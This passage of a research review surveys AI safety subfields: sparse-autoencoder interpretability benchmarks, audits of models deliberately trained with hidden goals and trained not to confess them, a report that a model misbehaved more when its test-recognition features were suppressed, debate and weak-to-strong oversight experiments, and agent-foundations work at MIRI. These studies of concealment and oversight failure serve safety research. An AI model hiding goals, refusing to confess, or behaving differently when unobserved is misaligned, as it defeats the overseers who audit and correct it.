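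| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the labels. When the researchers used examples to choose the features instead, the SAEs' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, level with a word counter that uses only the text, though the word counter probably benefited because another language model wrote the test passages. Choosing better features for detection did not improve steering.

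Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that those labels had led AxBench to underrate SAEs. They relabelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts about subjects such as cooking, law and physics, then steered the 9-billion-parameter model. With the new labels, SAEs came close to LoRA's score in AxBench but still did not match prompting. The new labels were also more accurate, since steering with a feature usually produced the topic its label named.

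The rebuttal shows that some SAE features behave as their labels describe. It is weaker evidence of how often a researcher looking for a particular concept will find such a feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of features and labels for each forum. They accepted that steering damages the model and is less useful in products than prompting, but recommended steering for checking labels.

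### When partly random SAEs score almost as well

Losing to a simple probe doesn't prove that an SAE has found the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to test more directly whether SAEs find the right ones. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, combined about 20 at a time to produce fake activations, and trained four SAE designs on those activations. Each SAE had the right number of features and level of sparsity.

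When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even if few of its directions match the true features. This matters for safety because a hidden goal that affects behaviour only occasionally might well be among the rare features. But the simulation represented concepts as random directions, and real ones may be easier or harder to separate.

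Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models and restricted the training of some SAEs, keeping part of each at or near random values. These SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts. They scored somewhat lower on explained variance, at 0.79 against 0.85.

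One of the crippled designs still left some room for learning. It let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point, a measure of how closely two directions align, stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that initially had no resemblance to a real concept could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The experiment casts more doubt on the standard measures than on SAEs, because a measure that barely separates trained features from constrained ones can't show that the trained ones are meaningful.

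In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Two of them failed badly, and at some settings their scores fell as an SAE received more training. The most reliable was a version of the 113-task test, whose accuracy varied by only about 0.2% when he repeated it on the same SAE. Even that test was poor at distinguishing SAEs of similar design. When he compared several closely related designs, the tests' rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08.

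This helps explain how the subfield could produce so many supposedly improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with so little agreement about whether they were better. A small design change could score better on one test by chance, and the next team would then build on it.

### Tracing circuits and searching for hidden goals

The evidence in favour of interpretability comes mostly from studies of how models reach particular answers. In their 2025 work on circuits, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace how features influence one another as a model answers a single prompt. They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute made of sparse features and graphed the connections between those features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they replaced the Texas features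 with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

Experiments like this test whether the features cause the answer, which most of the probing studies do not. But the researchers, who decided for themselves what counted as satisfying, reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their detailed examples come from those successes.

An exercise by Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had a clearer standard of success. In 2025 they trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward models used for post-training. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. The successful teams used SAEs but also searched the data and studied the model's behaviour.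 The exercise shows that auditors with enough access can find a planted goal, but it can't show how much of their success came from interpretability.

Comparing tools required more than a single model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, built 56 for *AuditBench* (2026). They started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

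The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. It had another model write many varied openings for a text and collected the target's continuations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. A technique that steered the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

Other tools that examined or altered the models' internals did better. The most useful were activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and a form of steering derived from prompts that made models confess. Each beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made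 little difference on models trained with examples of the behaviour, and often made the agent worse at auditing models with stronger training against confession.

These results may understate what the tools, including the SAEs, could do for a skilled person or a more capable agent. The agent sometimes ignored useful evidence from a tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. But the researchers planted every behaviour with fairly simple training, so the earlier caveat about planted goals also applies.

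### Full explanations or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from all this, partly because they want different things from interpretability. Some hope to fully reverse engineer models, describing everything a model has learned in terms people can understand. Others want tools that help with particular safety problems, even if most of the model remains unexplained. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the second approach as using lightweight methods, such as probes and steering, and checking them on proxy tasks. Its examples include "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", by Nanda, Engels and others at DeepMind.

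The DeepMind team had already made much of the pragmatic case in its report on SAEs. The team doubted that a model necessarily contains a neat set of "true concepts" to discover, but thought an approximate explanation could still be enough to debug a strange failure or catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step towards such uses, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods today.

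People who want fuller explanations can reply that this standard favours problems researchers already understand. A linear probe for harmful intent works because someone has thought of harmful intent and collected thousands of examples, which researchers can't do for a goal nobody has thought of. SAEs don't need labelled examples, so they might reveal things researchers would not have known to look for, as they did with the question marks in DeepMind's data. A sound method could also take years to outperform probes at the tasks probes are designed for.

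The DeepMind researchers accepted part of this. They said it was extremely hard to distinguish fundamental flaws in SAEs from fixable ones, and they encouraged work on the causes. They also found it hard to decide how much a single success or failure should change anyone's mind, since the task might have been a poor match for the tool. The question marks were weaker support for SAEs than they first appeared, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in their own datasets by simpler means, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

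Hidden-goal audits suit both pragmatists and people hoping for fuller explanations better than probing does. The audits have known answers, as the pragmatists want, and the auditor does not know in advance what to look for, which is the situation the others have in mind. So far SAEs have not done well in the largest such test, while some other internal tools have shown modest promise.

### What the new tests changed

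Before 2025, outsiders could easily confirm that a new SAE copied activations more accurately, but they had little way to tell whether it was useful. By the end of March 2025, three studies had compared SAEs with strong alternatives on tasks with known answers, and a leading team had changed its plans. A typical interpretability claim scored only 2 for agreement on the five-point checkability scale used earlier. A claim that one tool detects harmful requests better than another would score about 4. The target score has improved less, because detecting harmful requests is still fairly different from finding a hidden goal.

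The tests required no technical breakthrough. Linear probes were years old, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already scored SAEs on classification tasks in 2024. In 2025, researchers began to take strong alternatives seriously and published results that disappointed them. How checkable a subfield is therefore depends partly on which tests its researchers choose to run.

Money also helped. DeepMind paid to train Gemma Scope and released it for free. All three of the 2025 studies used it, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, who could run their experiment for most forums on a single machine within 24 hours. DeepMind's large early investment made later checks cheap for other researchers, including those who later showed the method's limits. This makes it harder to attribute the change to checkability alone, though funding alone had not been enough to settle whether SAEs were useful.

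The timing fits the checkability explanation better than the resource one, because a few months of better tests did more to answer that question than years of growth in papers had. The answer was mostly negative, so better checks have so far done more to help the subfield abandon a weak approach than to help it reach its goal. The 113-task test has become a routine measure. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports scores on it averaged over five training runs.

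Interpretability earns a grade of 1–2 against its stated goal. The case for 2 is that auditors found a planted objective and that simple probes detected harmful requests even when the jailbreaks were new. The safety organisation Apollo Research also found that probes beat SAEs at detecting deception. The case for 1 is that nobody has shown that interpretability tools reliably uncover hidden goals, and SAEs, the most prominent attempt at general understanding, recovered few of the features in a simulation where researchers knew the answers. Someone who wants useful tools could reasonably choose 2, while someone who wants a full explanation would probably choose 1.

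Interpretability has also begun to be used outside its own subfield. For Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising a test and found that the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. This is evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, which is hard to get from ordinary evaluations.

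## Scalable oversight: modest budgets and mixed experimental results

Post-training and interpretability both need someone who can recognise a good result, whereas scalable oversight is for cases where nobody can do so unaided. Researchers have mainly tried two approaches, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate between AI systems. Few people work in the subfield, but they have produced a steady series of experiments with clear right answers. The results differ on how much either approach helps.

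### Testing a judge who does not know the answer

Researchers test oversight methods on questions whose answers they withhold from the judge. The judge might be a person who hasn't read the relevant text, or a smaller model. Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this test in 2021, and researchers call it sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of a weaker and a stronger group of people. The method works if the weaker group can match the stronger one with the AI's help. Most experiments replace the stronger group with an answer key.

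Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AI systems argue before a less capable judge. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so training systems to win debates would also train them to be truthful.

Researchers measure whether debate helps by comparing it with simpler arrangements. In two of these, the judge answers either unaided or with full access to the information. In a third, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback can't tell a true answer from a false one.

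### One debate, step by step

Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of people. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to the ship's masters, and the rival answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes the arguments that writers made for both answers. The example below fits those arguments into the rules from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

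The judge, who can't see the story, starts at about 50%. Both debaters have read it. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation, which the software marks as genuine. The honest debater quotes the ship saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest debater replies that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

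The judge can't confirm that something is missing from a story they haven't read. But they can ask the dishonest debater to quote a passage that mentions a bounty hunter, and no such passage exists. The honest debater then quotes the ship saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The judge moves to 90% and ends the debate.

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

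score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. Here the judge continued once and scores −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20. If the bounty hunters had been the right answer, p would have been 10% and the score −3.37. Someone who stayed at 50% and stopped at once would score −1. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to tell them much.

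The judge in this example believed a claim without direct evidence because an opponent with every reason to refute it had failed to. Michael and colleagues think this is why debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants to convey the truth.

### From no effect to a large one

The first tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had 194 online workers choose between two answers after at most 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw selected quotations, and others saw the quotations and an argument for each answer. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. The researchers suspected that the arguments were weak because neither side could respond to the other, so they added replies in a later two-turn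 experiment. Sixteen of the best judges from a pilot had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 72% of the time with arguments and replies and 75% of the time without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all, and they recruited better debaters. Most of the 19 participants, who both debated and judged, were from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and a few different verdicts would have put it above the 0.05 threshold. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

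GPT-4's consultancy score was high partly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, and only 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better debates out of AI systems. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided. Language model judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate. In a tournament of 20 debaters, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The debate result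 matters for training because a developer can reward a model for winning debates without knowing which answer is right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit went beyond reading comprehension. The team, at Google DeepMind, ran nine tasks of 128 questions each, with language models as both debaters and judges, and made about five million model calls. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, gave the debaters and the judge the same information, so any disadvantage for the judge came from weaker knowledge or reasoning.

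Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges did clearly better with debate than unaided only when they were missing an article, and even then the weakest judge did not benefit. On the five text-only tasks that involved no article, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest judge worse. Giving a judge the missing article worked better than any debate.

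The same study contains a more encouraging result for training. When a consultant could choose its own side, judges mostly followed it whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

### Strong opinions and stronger opponents

Real supervisors often have opinions about the question they are judging, unlike judges asked about a science fiction story they have never read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies in which GPT-4o did the arguing. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over a consultancy.

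Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views, but under five and not statistically significant among sceptics. In both groups, only about half of the judges who started with the right answer kept it when a lone consultant argued for the wrong one.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They gave models chess-style ratings and had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They then modelled a chain in which each overseen model becomes the overseer of a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means winning about one game in 11, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other three games. Even debate failed too often to serve as a safeguard,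 and the rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

Results from 2026 are mixed in a new way, because they depend on who is judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had judges label a stronger model's answers for training, which is closer to the intended use, and reported that debate helped. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their differences step by step. Cooperation was 6.3% better on average for the weakest judges, but 2.8% and 3.7% worse for stronger ones. These figures come from one pair of advisers; the researchers left out a second pair because the judges hardly differed in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges.

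### Weak teachers and strong students

Weak-to-strong generalisation is an approach to oversight that does not rely on arguments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a capable model may already know how to do a task, so its supervisor only has to bring out that knowledge. The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had promised a large share of its computing power.

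The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and record its accuracy. They have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

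If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but the margin varied by task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the figure was only about 25%, but the researchers raised it to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for trusting its own confident predictions when they contradicted the teacher. In chess, students improved little on much weaker teachers, though passing the labels through intermediate-sized models helped. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task closest to how developers align models now, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

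Burns and colleagues gave reasons the real problem might be harder. Their models had learned from text written by people who could already do these tasks, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. A future model may also be very good at predicting what its human supervisors would say, including their mistakes, whereas the student models in the experiments seemed to have difficulty copying a small model's mistakes.

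In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to AI agents. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers first spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

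The agents clearly improved PGR, but they had access to an evaluation server, and calculating PGR requires the correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman system would not have. The agents also had many more working hours than two people have in a week. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production". If a method works on one small pair of models but not on a commercial one, the agents may have found something specific to that pair.

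### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how much the judge already knew. The table gives the share of correct judgements in the studies that reported comparable figures, ordered by how much debate increased that share.

| Study | Judges | What the judge lacked | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Time to read the whole story | 75% (with quotations) | Not tested | 72% |
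| Rahman and colleagues | People | The debaters' sources | 63% (before the debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | About 50% (starting guess) | 74% | 84% |

Debate helps judges most when they have no other information, partly because the debaters choose passages for them to read. The 2022 experiments tested this by showing some judges the quotations without the arguments, and judges who also saw the arguments did no better. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included that condition in their main comparison, so some of their gain may have come from the quotations. Kenton and colleagues' tasks without an article are a better guide to a future in which the AI's advantage is skill rather than access to information, and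 on those tasks debate helped little or not at all.

The choice of baseline matters almost as much. Consultancy is easy to beat because half the advisers are arguing for a wrong answer, and debate's advantage over it is the most consistent finding in this literature. We can be fairly confident that debate is safer than trusting a single AI adviser, but whether it beats a judge who thinks alone depends on the task.

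Debaters have also varied widely in skill. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. Khan and colleagues' debaters were better, but judges still went wrong most often because the arguments for the correct answer were weak. Stronger debaters might therefore improve the results, but they might also find better ways to deceive. Current models are poor subjects for testing deception because developers have trained them to be honest.

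The last difference is between human and model judges. Researchers use models because they are cheap and fast, but in Khan and colleagues' study, human judges did 12 points better than models under the same debate rules. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their model judges were trained to answer questions directly and had rarely seen a debate. If models learn less from a debate than people do, Kenton and colleagues' null results underrate debate. But Rahman and colleagues found that models given human-like personas did better than people, 78.5% against 70.1%, so correcting for the use of model judges isn't straightforward.

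### What the theorems prove

Debate also has a mathematical basis, which is why people still expect it to work on problems that judges can't follow. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, the other says the result is wrong, and the judge can check only one step. The claimant states the value at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after ten rounds, one step is left and the judge checks it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues used the theory of interactive proofs to show that a judge can in principle settle much harder problems this way than by reading one side's written proof.

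The earlier debate result assumed the honest debater could do an impractical amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced protocols in which both the judge and the honest debater do a manageable amount of work, and the honest debater still wins against an opponent with vastly more computing power.

Beth Barnes described another obstacle in 2020, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step fails, so the halving procedure breaks down. In response, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, the estimator only has to say how probable each one is, and the prover then picks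 an estimate to challenge. The honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the problem is stable, which roughly means that small errors in those probabilities don't change the overall verdict.

These proofs assume that the judge gets the small questions right and, as Kenton and colleagues point out, that training has already brought the debaters to their best strategies. The experiments meet neither condition well. Most of them prompt models to debate without training them to win, and the judge reads the whole transcript, whereas in the theory the judge rules on one small point. Debate's power in the theory comes from extra rounds, but Kenton and colleagues found that cutting three rounds to one made no significant difference. This suggests that their debates weren't narrowing the dispute in the way the proofs require.

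Some questions may not split into parts that a judge can rule on separately. Bowkis, Irving and colleagues warn that debate may fail because it has no good solution to the fuzzy task of combining results that share the same assumptions.

### What more money could settle

The published experiments were fairly cheap. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, or some 160 hours of judging, and even Khan and colleagues' much larger study needed only a little over a thousand hours of paid work. A larger budget could answer several of the open questions. None of these studies tested human judges on the full range of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, with quotations alone as a baseline and debaters trained to win. Kenton and colleagues call training the debaters "the full setup required to test scalable oversight methods". A well-funded group could run that experiment, and it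 would probably explain most of the conflict between the results in the table.

The experiment would still need an answer key, so it could not show whether debate works on questions that nobody can answer. Better-funded researchers can choose harder questions, up to the limit of what experts know. They can also use questions that will be answered later, such as the outcome of an experiment still in progress. I think the conflicting results so far are due more to money and care than to the design of the test. But the design is the main reason these experiments can't show whether debate works on questions nobody can answer, which is what people most want to know.

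One half of the subfield's goal is to supervise more capable systems. Results on this half could justify a grade of 2, because two separate groups found that debate helps judges who lack a text. They could also justify a 1, because the AI in those tests was better informed than the judges, not more capable, and most of the gains disappeared when its advantage was skill. Weak-to-strong results are also mixed, strong on language benchmarks but poor on human preferences.

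There is less evidence on the second half, knowing when the supervision is failing. In one of Khan and colleagues' conditions, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which answers to trust. But judges in Michael and colleagues' study were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 90% sure, and judges in Rahman and colleagues' study were overconfident above 80%. A grade of 1–2 is fair.

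## Agent foundations: little money and few outside tests

Debate experiments can be checked against known answers, but agent foundations researchers usually have nothing to compare their theories with. They try to describe mathematically what it means for any very capable agent to have beliefs and goals, how it would form concepts, and when it could trust its own future reasoning. They hope the descriptions will hold for systems that nobody has built yet.

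The standard model of a rational agent is a poor starting point for studying real AI systems. It assumes the agent stands outside its environment, receives observations through a fixed channel and has enough computing power to consider every possibility. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it is reasoning about, which is far too big for it to model in full, and it might one day rewrite its own code. Much of the subfield's work consists of removing one of these assumptions and looking for a replacement.

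### A market for mathematical claims

The subfield's best-known result, logical induction, removes probability theory's assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it already knows. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That would be a mathematical truth, so it would follow from 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfectly rational reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give it a 10% chance of being 7.

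Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a standard for such guesses in *Logical Induction*. They imagined a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day a slow process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proven statements. Traders are programs that look at the prices and place orders. They must run in polynomial time, which roughly means that their running time on day n can grow like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ.

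A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses have a fixed limit. Nobody knows which unproven statements are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every way consistent with the proofs so far. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50. By day 100 it owns shares that cost $50 and are worth $100, and by day 1,000 its profit is $500. The profit grows without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. For it to be one, the price would have to rise towards $1.

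The same kind of argument gives less obvious results. If nobody can predict distant digits of π efficiently, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because at 15 cents a trader could keep selling shares that pay out 10 cents on average. A logical inductor can also give true statements high prices before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each successive input takes longer to run. Anyone can check a single case by waiting for the program to finish. From some point on, the market prices the nth case at close to $1 by day n, even if the program won't finish on that input for another million days.

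Statements about the market itself cause a difficulty, as with the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. Otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. No price would settle the market if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, so Garrabrant and colleagues require each order to change smoothly as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

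They also proved that logical inductors exist, by describing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm lists every eligible trader and gives each one many copies with different budgets, so that a copy with a budget of b dollars can't lose more than b. It then merges all of these into one giant trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has the weight

2^−(k+b)

The third trader's copy with a $4 budget therefore has a weight of 1/128. With these weights, the giant trader can never lose more than $2 in total. Each day the algorithm sets prices at which the giant trader can gain only a tiny amount, and these amounts shrink so fast that their sum stays limited. No single trader can make unlimited profits, because the giant trader would then make at least a fixed fraction of them, such as 1/128, and its profits would be unlimited too.

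*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, lists twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. The team designed logical inductors with only two of these in mind, namely that a computer can produce the probabilities and that no practical bettor can exploit them. The other ten turned out to follow, including assigning sensible frequencies to patterns that look random and expecting one's future beliefs to be more accurate than one's present ones.

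No one could use the algorithm in practice. Its running time is enormous, and nobody can calculate in general how long to wait before trusting a price. Suppose someone could calculate, for any statement and any threshold below $1, a day after which the price must stay above the threshold if the statement is provable. They could then run the market while searching for a proof. They would eventually either find a proof or, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, see the price below a threshold after the calculated day. Either result would show whether the statement is provable, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every statement.

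The algorithm also can't prioritize a question that someone wants answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge these limits and compare their result with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, but its idea of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. They hope logical induction will lead to practical methods in the same way. Ten years later, no widely used method appears to have come from it.

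### MIRI's verdict on its own research

All five authors worked at MIRI, whose record comes closest to showing what happens when an organisation pays people to do this kind of research for years. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then moved in 2017 to more engineering-heavy projects. It kept the later work private by default, for fear of speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI.

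MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, who wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. They had been looking for a new way to build AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on the training methods behind modern machine learning. Even with full access to the research and three years of results, Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Outsiders had even less to go on, because MIRI had not published the work.

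It isn't clear that a lack of money held agent foundations back. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about 30 times the itemised grants that agent foundations received in 2023 and 2024 combined. MIRI's total covers the whole organisation, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, so the research cost less. Still, a few million dollars a year doesn't seem to guarantee results in this kind of theory.

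The admission of failure is limited evidence about agent foundations, because MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced cuts only to the projects begun in 2017. A smaller team had continued working on agent foundations in parallel, and MIRI named two agent foundations frameworks as the most interesting public work of the year.

This team survived until 2024, but MIRI did not try to expand it in 2021 or 2022, despite receiving very large donations in 2021. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority, because MIRI's leaders doubted that anyone would solve alignment in time. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about "this type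 of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

MIRI's leaders were therefore judging the speed of the work against their forecast of when dangerous AI would arrive. A funder who expects dangerous AI to take 40 years could accept everything they said about the research and still fund it. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause in AI development would not support the research a pause is meant to allow time for.

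Opinions of the team's work also vary within MIRI. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The favourable judgement of the agent foundations team rests on its influence within a community that MIRI did much to create.

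In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that dealing with MIRI's decision to end its team, applying for grants and looking for jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. More than a month after the team ended, he had not secured funding. In a subfield of perhaps 8 to 40 people, a few such cases are a noticeable loss.

### The work that continues

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, one of two frameworks that MIRI singled out in 2020, are an example of the kind of progress the subfield makes. In this framework, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how an observer chooses to divide up a situation, so the same theory can describe a company as one agent or as many.

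Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with worlds too complicated for any of the reasoner's hypotheses to describe fully. For example, every second digit in a long string of 0s and 1s might be 0, while the rest follow no pattern the reasoner could learn. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a probability for every digit. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0" without specifying probabilities for the others, then choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. This is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove guarantees about what idealised agents can learn and achieve.

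In their natural latents project, John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which two agents that model the same world must both arrive at certain shared concepts, such as the temperature of a gas. Anyone can estimate the temperature from any large enough part of the gas, and once they know it, measuring one part tells them almost nothing more about a distant part. If these conditions hold widely, an advanced AI's concepts might translate into human ones, which would make it easier to specify what people want.

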